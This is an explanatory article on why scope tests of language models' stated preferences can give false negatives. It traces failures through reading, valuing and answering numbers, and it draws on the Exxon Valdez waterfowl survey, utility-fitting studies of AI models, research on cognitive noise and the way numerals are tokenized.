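# Number handling as a cause of false negatives in scope tests of AI values

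## Scope tests, and how a number can fail to reach the answer

A scope test checks whether the value someone places on an outcome changes with the amount of that outcome. The tester asks the same question with low and high stakes, meaning a small and a large amount of the outcome, and compares the answers. Economists use scope tests on surveys that put a money value on things nobody buys or sells, such as wild birds or clean rivers. Testers can also give them to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A flat result, with much the same answer for both amounts, may mean that the respondent cares no more about the larger one. With a language model, it may also mean that the model mishandled the number.

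### The waterfowl survey

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports an often-retold flat result. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon hired a group at the non-profit Research Triangle Institute to examine contingent valuation, the practice of asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon had an interest in the outcome because government trustees could use such surveys to claim damages. Kevin Boyle, a member of the group, later wrote that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the work was done.

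The questionnaire was about migratory waterfowl that land in waste-oil holding ponds in the southwestern United States, though retellings often say seabirds. It described a regulation that would put wire-net covers over the ponds. Shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta filled in one of three versions, assigned at random. The versions differed only in how many bird deaths the covers would prevent each year.

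| Deaths prevented per year | Answers analysed | Mean offer | Median offer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | $187 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | $132 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | $166 |

The researchers found no significant difference between any pair of versions in either of the two statistical tests they ran on the distributions. They had dropped about 29 per cent of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because the respondent gave no figure or wrote zero in protest at the question, but they report that other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusion.

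Scope elasticity puts a number on how flat this is. It is the percentage change in the response for a one per cent change in the stakes, and for two points it works out as

scope elasticity = ln(larger-stakes response ÷ smaller-stakes response) ÷ ln(larger stakes ÷ smaller stakes)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the waterfowl the stakes rise a hundredfold and the mean offer rises by a tenth, so the elasticity is ln(88/80) ÷ ln(100), or 0.095 ÷ 4.605, which is about 0.02. An elasticity of 0 is perfectly flat. An elasticity of 1 is proportional, and would have taken the mean offer from $80 to $8,000. Nobody should expect that from people with ordinary incomes, and the hypothesis under test was only that offers would rise. But even an elasticity of 0.5 would have produced a mean of $800.

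Individual offers varied a great deal, so noise could be hiding a real increase. A rough 95 per cent interval, worked out from the table, puts the difference between the smallest and largest versions between −$21 and +$37. The top of that range corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.08. Desvousges and colleagues also estimated means with models that took account of respondents' characteristics. Those estimates rose from $57 to $70 in one specification and from $76 to $117 in another, for elasticities of about 0.04 and 0.09. The exact elasticity depends on the method, but all of these figures are close to zero.

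Economists have argued for three decades about what the flatness means. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defenders of contingent valuation concede that a survey can produce insensitive answers but dispute that respondents are insensitive in general. There is also no agreed standard for passing a scope test. An expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that make a survey unreliable, which leaves open how much responsiveness is adequate. Desvousges and two co-authors proposed criteria in 2012, which Chapman, Bishop and colleagues disputed in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). According to the 1992 monograph, the experiment does not determine the cause of the flatness. The table would look the same whether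 respondents had no greater wish to save the larger number of birds, skimmed past the figure, or had in mind a sum that they give to any good cause.

### Why welfare researchers want such a test

Some researchers study whether AI systems could have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. Much of their evidence consists of preferences, which language models state very readily. The models learn from human writing, in which people complain about dull work and object to rudeness, so a fluent statement of dislike is weak evidence of anything beyond that writing. A scope test is a little more demanding because it varies the quantity. If a model's stated aversion to a task reflects something bad for the model, 10,000 repetitions should ordinarily weigh more than ten. If the answer ignores the quantity, the model may be expressing an attitude to the topic, much as a shopper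 might write "$25" to show approval of ducks.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) derives scores for experiences from models' preferences. The researchers placed pairs of conversation transcripts in a model's context, formatted as though the model had taken part in them, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They used many such choices to estimate a score for each experience with a Thurstonian statistical model, which gives every option an average value and a spread, and so allows for an AI that picks A over B most of the time but not always. They also estimated a zero point, intended to separate good experiences from bad ones, and collected direct ratings of happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 AI models, the ratings and the choice-based scores had an average correlation of 0.47, with closer agreement in more capable models.

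Center for AI Safety researchers report that, on the resulting scale, creative and intellectual work scores +1.32, tedious tasks score −0.33 and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules score −1.63. The figure for tedious tasks is a category average, so it shows the direction of the preference and its strength relative to other categories, but not whether a thousand times as much tedium would score any lower, which a scope test is meant to measure.

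Stated preferences can also be compared with behavior. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), by Tagliabue and Dung, compared what models said they preferred with what they chose when they moved through a virtual environment and selected conversation topics, and found a notable degree of agreement. It is also unclear whose preference these methods measure. *Studying AI Welfare Empirically*, a 2026 working paper by Long and colleagues at Eleos AI Research and New York University, distinguishes the underlying model, the single running instance and the persona it presents to a user. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) points out that a measuring instrument may fail to tell these apart. A scope test in a chat window has the same limitation, because the rating may belong to the persona.

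Passing a scope test does not show that a system has welfare. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives the main reason in an assessment of the wellbeing study and two others. Valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a mental state, comes in degrees, so we would expect it to produce responses that grow with the stakes. But preferences and plain judgements of value also come in degrees. A person can judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without a feeling ten times as strong, or any feeling at all. An actor can track how much pain a character is in without feeling it. A language model that rates 10,000 repetitions as worse than ten could be doing any of these things, or could have learned from its training text that bigger numbers go with stronger words.

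Researchers who are more optimistic about measurement also ask for more than one graded response. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) concerns states that play the role of welfare in a system's behaviour, whether or not they give the system moral standing. It proposes attributing such a state only after checking, among other things, that several measures agree and that the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it. Passing a scope test would be modest evidence in such a programme. Failing one looks more informative, since a stated aversion that never responds to quantity probably doesn't reflect a harm that accumulates. That inference holds only if the quantity reached the computation that produced the answer.

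### From the numeral to the rating

Suppose a tester asks a model to rate, from 1 to 7, its aversion to copying out the same address 10 times, then asks about 10,000 times in a separate conversation, and the model answers 5 both times. Some vocabulary for how these systems work will help explain what might have happened.

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or short runs of digits. The number 10 may be a single token, while 10,000 may be several. At each successive layer of computation, the model has a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Everything the model has computed about the text so far must be somewhere in these lists. A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to recover some quantity from hidden states. Williams reports that in the wellbeing study, probes on twelve models predicted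 the models' choices with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent for scores fitted directly to the choices. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

The numeral is the written form, such as 10,000 or 10⁴, and the magnitude is the size it stands for. A model has to go through three stages to get from the numeral to a rating: reading, valuing and answering. It forms a magnitude from the numeral, attaches a value to that magnitude (here, a degree of aversion), and turns the value into a response that the question allows. These names refer to stages of a computation and don't imply experience. Real models may not carry out the stages in separate places, but the division is useful because each stage can fail in its own way, and a failure in any of them can make the final rating less sensitive to the number.

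The reading stage fails if the model does not combine the tokens of 10,000 into a quantity much larger than 10, or if it represents both numbers only as "several times". The later stages then cannot respond to the difference between them.

Failures in valuing are harder to identify. The model may form both magnitudes correctly but base its aversion only on the task description, for example by rating any copying task a 5 because copying is dull. If the same model would reject the longer job when asked a question that depends on the number of repetitions, then it does value the larger stakes more and did not use the number here. If it shows no such concern however the question is asked, the flat rating accurately reflects its values.

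Answering fails when the model values two outcomes differently but its response doesn't show the difference. The model may habitually give a 5 to anything mildly unpleasant, or it may have learned in training to give the same guarded reply to every question about its feelings. A 1-to-7 scale also makes it impossible to respond proportionally to a thousandfold rise in stakes. Even if the rating moved from 1 to 7, the elasticity would be ln(7) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 0.28, and that generously assumes that a rating of 6 means twice the aversion of a 3.

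The table below works through the example with invented values. In the first three rows, the system gives more weight to a larger number of repetitions whenever that number reaches the answer.

| What happens | Magnitudes formed | Aversion attached | Ratings | Verdict of "no sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the larger numeral | 10 and about 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | False negative |
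| It reads both numerals but leaves the number unused | 10 and 10,000 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | False negative |
| It attaches different values but answers 5 out of habit | 10 and 10,000 | 5 and 40 | 5 and 5 | False negative |
| It does not value the larger stakes more | 10 and 10,000 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | Correct |

The format of a question can greatly affect the answers that people and models give. In a companion experiment on oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues found that 34 per cent of respondents asked to pay $1,000 agreed, while only 3 per cent of those who had to name their own figure offered that much. Offers were insensitive to scope under both formats, so changing the format may not fix the problem. Hung put 15 outcomes relevant to welfare, such as shutdown and repetitive work, to eight language models through five question formats. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences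 from another's, 87.6 per cent depended on the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4 per cent was stable across formats. The exact split is uncertain because the paper came out of a short research sprint and three of the models gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. Hung did not measure elasticity by varying the stakes, but if so much of a measured preference depends on the format, a flat line from a single format is weak evidence about the model.

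A false negative is a scope test that shows no sensitivity to stakes in a system that does value larger stakes more. Finding a fault in how the model handles the number establishes neither part of this definition. A model can misread 10,000 and also be indifferent to how often it copies an address, in which case the test result is correct by accident. A flat result remains unexplained, and can't be called a false negative, until a tester has evidence that the model values larger stakes more once it has read the number, used it and had room to express the result.

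## Why a flat response does not show where the fault lies

A tester cannot determine from flat ratings alone whether the fault lies in reading, valuing or answering. Each stage may compress the differences it receives, and the compressions multiply, so many combinations of the three can produce the same flat ratings.

### How the elasticities combine

Suppose each stage is a power function, which means that it raises its input to a fixed exponent. Reading turns N repetitions into a magnitude M proportional to N^r. Valuing turns M into a value V proportional to M^w, and answering turns V into a response proportional to V^q. Substituting each expression into the next makes the response proportional to N^(r × w × q). That combined exponent is the scope elasticity, so

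scope elasticity = reading elasticity × valuing elasticity × answering elasticity

Real stages may not be exact power functions, but the chain rule gives the same product for any smooth stages over a small change in stakes. The three elasticities may then vary across the range.

The table lists four invented systems, each with a scope elasticity of 0.1, so a hundredfold rise in stakes multiplies the response by 100^0.1, or about 1.6.

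| System | Reading | Valuing | Answering | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads large numbers | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Values larger stakes only slightly more | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Squeezes its answers into a narrow band | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loses something at every stage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A tester who sees only stakes and responses knows the last column and none of the others.

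Because a single zero makes the whole product zero, fixing one fault may leave the response flat if there is another. If a model misreads the numeral and also gives every unpleasant task a 5, making the numeral clearer will leave the ratings flat, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model had read the original numeral correctly. For the same reason, the flat offers under both formats of the oil-spill experiment show at most that the format was not the only cause.

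Independent evidence about one stage narrows the possibilities for the others. If the scope elasticity is 0.1 and a separate task puts the reading elasticity at 0.5, the elasticities of valuing and answering must multiply to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the reading elasticity is 0, this division is impossible, and the scope test provides no information about value.

### Two explanations for one curve

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) examined whether language models have coherent values. The researchers had a model choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty, by replying only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

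To these frequencies they fitted a Thurstonian model, as the later *AI Wellbeing* study did. With μx for the average utility of outcome x and σx² for its variance, the model predicts that

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a gap of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 into 84 per cent and a gap of 2 into 98 per cent.

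Some of the outcomes had the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a given country or years of healthy life for a given person. For each X, Mazeika and colleagues drew a curve through the average utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + c

where a and c are constants for that X. The curve fitted closely for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They left an entity out of further analysis if the mean squared error of its fit exceeded 0.05. That rule removes erratic responses but not flat ones, since a flat line is a perfect logarithmic curve with a = 0.

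Scope elasticity is a poor measure here because these utilities have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every average utility changes none of the predicted choices but alters the percentage changes used to calculate elasticity. The slope a is more useful. Each doubling of N adds a × 0.69 to the utility, whether N goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

An economist would probably take the curve as a sign of diminishing value. On that account the model reads N accurately, and each further life or year adds less than the one before:

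magnitude = N, and U = a × ln(magnitude) + c

But the curve would look the same if the model stored the number in logarithmic form and attached value in direct proportion to the stored quantity:

magnitude = ln(N), and U = a × magnitude + c

The two accounts give the same utility at every N, so they predict the same choices for every pair of outcomes. Asking more often, or about more quantities, cannot distinguish them. Intermediate cases fit equally well. For example, if the model reads N as N^r and its value is logarithmic in that reading with slope A, then U = A × r × ln(N) + c, and the fitted slope a is the product A × r.

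Storing numbers logarithmically need not cause a fault, because later layers could convert them back to a linear scale before attaching value. So evidence that language models encode numbers roughly logarithmically makes the second account plausible but does not establish it.

Curves that are not logarithmic can also pass the fit test. The plot for GPT-4o covers roughly 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life years, a unit that counts years of life weighted by health. Suppose a model valued these years in proportion to their number but read the number with an elasticity of 0.4, so that its utility followed N^0.4. If its utility rose by two units between 0.1 and 10 years, and a researcher sampled it at 0.1, 1 and 10, the mean squared error around the best logarithmic fit would be about 0.04, below the 0.05 threshold.

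The explanation for a flat curve also affects how to interpret the exchange rates calculated from it, because a flatter curve produces more extreme rates whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates from their curves and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. For two goods with the same slope a, whose constants differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d ÷ a). A reading elasticity of 0.5 halves a and leaves d unchanged, so it squares the exchange rate. An apparent rate of ten to one would then correspond to about three to one in a model that read the numbers accurately.

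Exchange rates also move when the numerals stay the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes from a set of 50. They embedded the choices in four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script) and also presented them on their own. They calculated the exchange rate for each pair of outcomes by dividing one fitted utility by the other, with "no change" fixed at zero. At the median, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For rates between human lives and sums of money, it was 1.89 times the smallest.

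Misread numerals are an unlikely cause of these shifts, because a numeral is the same in a school essay as in a Reddit post, although the surrounding task could conceivably affect how a model processes it. The settings more probably changed the models' values, or the answers they treated as fitting. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in preference from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects.

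### Whether noisy choices could draw the same curve

On a third account, the model reads the numbers accurately and values lives in proportion to their number, but its utilities vary more at larger quantities. If the utility of N lives averages N, with a standard deviation of half of N, then under the Thurstonian formula the probability of preferring the larger of two quantities depends only on their ratio. The model would choose 20 lives over 10 in 81 per cent of trials, and 2,000 over 1,000 equally often. Logarithmic utility with constant noise also makes the probability depend only on the ratio.

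The two patterns differ at large ratios. With noise proportional to N, the model would choose ten times as many lives in 96 per cent of trials, and no ratio would raise this above 98 per cent. Logarithmic utility with constant noise, set to give the same 81 per cent for a doubling, predicts 99.9 per cent for a tenfold difference. With 20 answers per pair, the first pattern gives less than one contrary answer on average and the second almost none, so a tester would need many pairs to tell them apart.

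Mazeika and colleagues' model fits a separate variance for each outcome, so it could in principle capture growing noise in the variances and recover average utilities that rise in a straight line with N. The averages rose logarithmically instead, which is some evidence against growing noise as the explanation.

How much evidence a flat response provides depends on how well the data determine the variances. In the main experiment, Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 comparisons to estimate 1,000 parameters, an average and a variance for each of 500 outcomes. Many comparisons provide little information about variance. Two outcomes with equal average utilities are each chosen half the time whatever their variances, and an outcome with a much higher average than its alternative is chosen close to 100 per cent of the time for a wide range of variances. If the fit assigns similar variances to large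 and small quantities for lack of evidence, noise that grows with N will appear as a bend in the averages. A tester can check for this by plotting the fitted standard deviations against N, and by simulating choices with known growing noise to see whether the fitting procedure recovers it.

### How a noisy reading flattens an estimate

Noise can also enter before people attach any value to an amount. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) model this to explain why people turn down small gambles that are favourable on average. The model assumes that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely and make the best use they can of that impression.

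The effect on stakes follows in a few steps. Let x be the natural logarithm of the true stakes.

1. The reader receives a signal equal to x plus a random error with mean 0 and variance v.
2. Before seeing the numeral, the reader expects log stakes to lie around some typical value m, with variance s. This expectation is the prior.
3. If the error and the prior both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate that is a weighted average of the two: b × signal + (1 − b) × m, where b = s ÷ (s + v).
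4. Over many readings the errors cancel, and the average estimate is m + b × (x − m).

So the log estimate rises by b for each unit increase in log stakes. The estimate itself is proportional to N^b, which makes b the reading elasticity. With no noise, b is 1. When the noise variance equals the prior variance, b is 0.5, and the reader treats stakes 100 times larger as 10 times larger. If the prior centres on 1,000, the reader treats 10 as about 100 and 100,000 as about 10,000.

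Even a careful reader would make these errors, because shrinking towards the prior gives the smallest expected squared error, in logarithms, achievable with such a noisy signal. Khaw and colleagues therefore describe risk aversion as a sort of perceptual bias that is also an optimal decision rule, given the limits of the mental representation.

Their gambles show how a reading fault can pass for a value. In the choice rule, as Garcia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, sets it out, people favour a gamble with probability p of winning when

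ln(prize ÷ sure amount) > ln(1 ÷ p) ÷ b

If b = 1, a person tends to choose an even chance of a prize over a sure amount when the prize is more than twice the sure amount, which is the break-even point. If b = 0.5, the prize has to be more than four times the sure amount. A person with b = 0.5 would usually turn down an even chance of $30 for a certain $10, giving up $5 on average, and would seem to dislike risk without disliking it.

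The explanation also applies to bids. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people what they would pay for a lottery and found a log-linear relationship between the bid and the payoff. Their model can account for this by treating every departure from risk-neutral bidding as an optimal adjustment to cognitive noise.

Averaging a model's answers to 20 repeats of the same question removes much of the random scatter but not the shrinkage, because each answer is already based on an estimate pulled towards the prior. A smooth, highly repeatable curve can therefore still have a low b.

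Khaw and colleagues were describing people, and their account may not apply to language models. A language model normally performs the same internal computation each time it receives the same prompt, apart from the random selection of output tokens. The variance v would therefore have to represent errors that differ between numerals, wordings or contexts. Training could still favour shrinkage, because a system that represents numbers imprecisely can reduce its average error by shifting its estimates towards typical values. Whether a particular model does this would have to be tested.

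### Experiments on people

Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, tested the idea by making amounts of money harder to read without changing their value. In a laboratory in Mainz, 300 students each made 240 choices between taking one sum for themselves and giving another to someone else. Half saw plain amounts, while the others saw each amount as an addition, such as €3.52 + €1.14 instead of €4.66. Students were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups should have been about equally generous.

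The additions flattened the responses. When keeping the money meant getting nothing, students chose to keep it 1.0 per cent of the time in the plain group and 3.2 per cent in the arithmetic group. When the student's own payment was larger than the other person's, they chose to keep it 98.4 and 95.5 per cent of the time. In the noisy-reading model that Witzig fitted, with the prior variance set at 1, the noise variance rose from about 0.10 to 0.16 and the weight b fell from 0.911 to 0.862.

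Judged only by its choices, the arithmetic group also looked more altruistic. It kept the money in 42.9 per cent of choices, compared with 45.2 per cent in the plain group. Harder numbers can therefore change how strong a value appears, as well as how sensitive it appears to the stakes.

Witzig concluded that the altruism choices alone could not identify the cause of the flatter responses. The additions might have blurred the students' perception of the amounts or their sense of how much they cared about the other person, and a model with noise only in the preference predicted the choices almost as well as the full model. He had also asked the same students to judge whether A was larger than half of B, using the same numbers but with no generosity involved. The plain group was right in 96.98 per cent of trials and the arithmetic group in 92.26 per cent, and responses were again flatter with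 the additions. Estimates that combined the two tasks pointed to the perception of the numbers as the main source of the difference.

Other research on people suggests something similar. Witzig cites a 2024 study by Enke and colleagues, covering more than 30 experiments, on how people's uncertainty about their own decisions moderates their reactions to changes in a problem. He also cites Frydman and Jin, who found that people's choices between lotteries correlate with how well they tell numbers apart. Among Witzig's own participants, those who scored higher on a numeracy test and on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, had lower estimated noise. These are correlations between people, and participants who pay more attention may do better on all of these measures.

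Number perception still left much of the students' behaviour unexplained. With the altruism and comparison data combined, a model with no noise in the preference itself was considerably worse at predicting altruistic choices. Holding the participant and the pair of amounts fixed, Witzig also found that students who chose A in a comparison had been 4.8 percentage points more likely to keep the money in the matching altruism trial. The link was statistically reliable, but the regression explained only about a thousandth of the variation (R² = 0.001).

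Ordinary imprecision about numbers also looks far too weak to explain the waterfowl survey's elasticity of about 0.02. A fall in b from 0.911 to 0.862 reduces the reading elasticity by about 5 per cent. For reading noise alone to produce the survey's result, the noise variance would have to be 49 times the prior variance. Even if valuing and answering had already reduced the elasticity to 0.5, the noise variance would still have to be 24 times the prior variance. The students' noise variance was at most about a sixth of the assumed prior variance. Noise may differ between small sums of money and large numbers of birds, but it seems more likely that many shoppers noticed the figure and did not use it.

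### Flat answers from a system that reads well

If a tester independently shows that a model's reading elasticity is close to 1, a flat line means that the product of its valuing and answering elasticities is about zero. Either one could be the cause, so the flat line does not show that the model places no value on larger stakes, or even on the outcome itself.

A model may give a flat response because it refuses to trade. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person will refuse whether it would save ten people or a thousand, even though they understand the difference. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities represent such constraints badly, since an absolute prohibition would need an infinite value. A forced choice between "A" and "B" also gives the model no way to object, so it may repeat one letter.

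When a model picks the same letter whichever way two options are ordered, it is easy to mistake this for indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and average the two orders into a 50–50 preference. In support, they show that this averaging makes their fitted utilities more accurate on comparisons not used in the fit. The interpretation is convincing for the car, because GPT-4o preferred the money at the higher sum and the car at the lower one. But a model that refused to compare two groups of lives, or could not tell two long numerals apart, might also repeat one letter and would receive the same 50–50 score.

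Value may also level off as quantities grow. Imagine a model whose aversion to N repetitions of a task is proportional to N ÷ (N + 10). Going from 1 repetition to 10 raises the aversion from 0.09 to 0.50, an elasticity of about 0.74. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it from 0.990 to 0.9999, an elasticity of about 0.002. A tester who used only the larger pair would correctly find that the model is almost insensitive in that range, but would be wrong to infer that it doesn't mind how often it does the task.

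The answer may also mostly express an attitude to the topic, with a small addition for quantity. The waterfowl averages of $80 and $88 fit people paying about $80 to support protecting birds, plus four thousandths of a cent per bird. A language model's rating could work the same way, starting at 5 for tedious copying and rising by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in the number of copies. Between 10 copies and 10,000, the underlying rating would rise from 5.1 to 5.4. On a scale of whole numbers, the model would answer 5 both times, even though it had read the number correctly and given the longer job more weight.

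## How language models encode the size of a number

The reading stage begins before the model does any calculation, when a program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens. Where it splits a numeral affects how much work the model must do to recover the number's size. Training also matters, because models see some numbers far more often than others. Researchers disagree about how hidden states represent that size, and the representation would affect which stakes a model has trouble telling apart.

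### From numeral to tokens

Early tokenizers treated numerals like words and gave a token to any string that was common enough in a sample of text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that in GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, nearly every three-digit multiple of 10 had its own token, but other three-digit numbers followed no clear pattern. For example, 710 might be one token and 711 two.

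Most developers now split numbers into tokens by a fixed rule. Some tokenizers give each digit its own token, while others group digits into chunks of up to three, counting from the left or the right. In the table, ¦ marks a boundary between tokens.

| Scheme | 2000 | 200000 | 1234567 | 12345678 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 2¦0¦0¦0 | 2¦0¦0¦0¦0¦0 | 1¦2¦3¦4¦5¦6¦7 | 1¦2¦3¦4¦5¦6¦7¦8 | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3, probably Gemini 2.5 |
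| Up to three digits, from the left | 200¦0 | 200¦000 | 123¦456¦7 | 123¦456¦78 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.1, probably Claude |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 2¦000 | 200¦000 | 1¦234¦567 | 12¦345¦678 | Trinity Large |

Grouping digits in threes from the left splits 1234567 into 123¦456¦7, which stands for 123 × 10,000 + 456 × 10 + 7. Grouping from the right gives 1¦234¦567, or 1 × 1,000,000 + 234 × 1,000 + 567. If we add an 8 to the end, the left-hand scheme gives 123¦456¦78. The first two chunks look the same, but each is worth ten times as much. The right-hand scheme gives 12¦345¦678, where every chunk has changed but they still count millions, thousands and units.

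The token 123 does not indicate its scale. When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, the token's multiplier can be any power of ten, depending on how many digits follow. *IGC* (2025), which builds a calculator into Meta's Llama 3.1, likewise notes that the length of the whole numeral determines which token holds the thousands. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the hidden state for the first token cannot reflect that length, and the model can determine the magnitude only at the numeral's last token or later. Grouping from the right limits the multipliers to powers of 1,000, but the model must still work out from position whether 123 means 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000, as *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) points out.

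This matters for scope tests because testers often raise the stakes by adding zeros. When the three waterfowl quantities are written without commas, a tokenizer that groups digits from the left splits them into 200¦0, 200¦00 and 200¦000. All three begin with the same token and differ only in the final token of zeros.

Singh and Strouse showed that the direction of the chunks can affect what a model computes. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, with and without commas. These models have no tokens that mix digits with commas, so placing a comma every three digits from the right forces right-hand chunks. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. Other separators, such as the # sign, worked about as well, so the benefit did not come from commas being familiar.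 GPT-3.5 did worst with left-hand chunks when the sum had more digits than either number added, getting only 8.25 per cent of those sums right. In nearly all its errors, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second chunk starts, was wrong.

The effect shrank in larger models but has not disappeared. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), GPT-5 is more likely to misalign digits in arithmetic when a numeral's last token has only one or two digits. But exact arithmetic requires more precision than a scope test, where a rating needs only the rough size of the number. Tokenization may also matter less for judgements of size. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found consistent patterns in how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 compare measurements, although Qwen3 mostly uses one token per digit and Olmo 3 mostly uses one per group of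 three.

Anyone can inspect the tokenizer of an open model. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Meta used one token per digit in Llama 2 and switched to groups of three digits in Llama 3. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse's finding as the reason for grouping digits from the right.

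For closed models, researchers have to infer the scheme. *AI-rithmetic* reported that the token count Google's software returns for Gemini 2.5 rises by one for every digit, and found strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 uses a scheme similar to GPT-4o's. In September 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test* measured token counts for two Claude models by lengthening a number one digit at a time, up to 40 digits. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and at every third digit after that. A tester can repeat this on any model that reports token counts, but it shows only the size of the chunks, not whether they are formed from the left or the right, because 1¦234¦567 and 123¦456¦7 both have three tokens.

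### Common and rare numbers

Small numbers appear in text far more often than large ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The frequency of an integer N fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.77. On that curve, a number ten times as large appears about a sixth as often, and 10 appears about 35 times as often as 1,000.

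The curve doesn't show people's preference for round numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that the frequencies of the numbers from 0 to 999 rise and fall in regular cycles of 2, 5 and 10, as we would expect if writers favour even numbers and multiples of 5 and 10. A tester who uses 10,000 as a stake is therefore probably using a much more familiar number than 10,437.

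Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, that language models are more accurate on problems containing numbers that occur more often in their training text. They studied three models from EleutherAI, a research group that had published the models' training text, and counted how often each number occurred in it. They compared accuracy on problems containing the most frequent tenth of the numbers with accuracy on problems containing the least frequent tenth. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), the gap was 77.6 percentage points in multiplication and 16.8 points in addition when the prompt contained two worked examples. The numbers they compared were all below 100, and even the rarer ones occurred millions of times.

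These are correlations, and frequent numbers may be easier to calculate with, as 20 is easier to multiply by than 23. But roundness does not explain why GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Razeghi and colleagues also found that frequency hardly mattered in one task. The model converted decades to years almost perfectly once it had eight examples, probably because it only had to add a zero.

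Few researchers have followed this up in large recent models. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models for studying how abilities develop during training, examined the effect at different model sizes and stages of training. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did badly on the arithmetic task however common the numbers were. *Benford's Curse* (2025) links models' numerical errors to a bias towards certain digits, and that bias to the unequal frequencies of numbers in training text.

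Fu and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on different versions of the same text. They then tested whether a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of the values in a token's vector, could recover the last digit of a number. A score of 0 meant chance and 100 meant perfect. The probe scored 85.4 with the original text and 28.8 when they moved sequences of numbers from one passage to another. When they replaced every number with a random one but kept the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance.

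A model therefore learns a number partly from the words and other numbers near it, so it may learn a common number poorly if the surrounding text is uninformative. However, the experiment tested last digits in small models, so it does not show how precisely a large model represents 200,000.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, argue that many numbers occur too rarely for a model to learn their value. They ask how often 153 would have to appear before a model learned how it differs from 154, but do not measure this. A rare long numeral can still consist of common tokens. If a tokenizer splits 48217 into 482¦17, the model will have seen both chunks many times, and the difficulty lies in combining them.

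### Competing accounts of the internal code

Researchers have described the hidden states for numbers as a logarithmic scale, a linear scale, a set of circles and a mixture of size and spelling. These descriptions come from different measurements, and several can be true of the same model.

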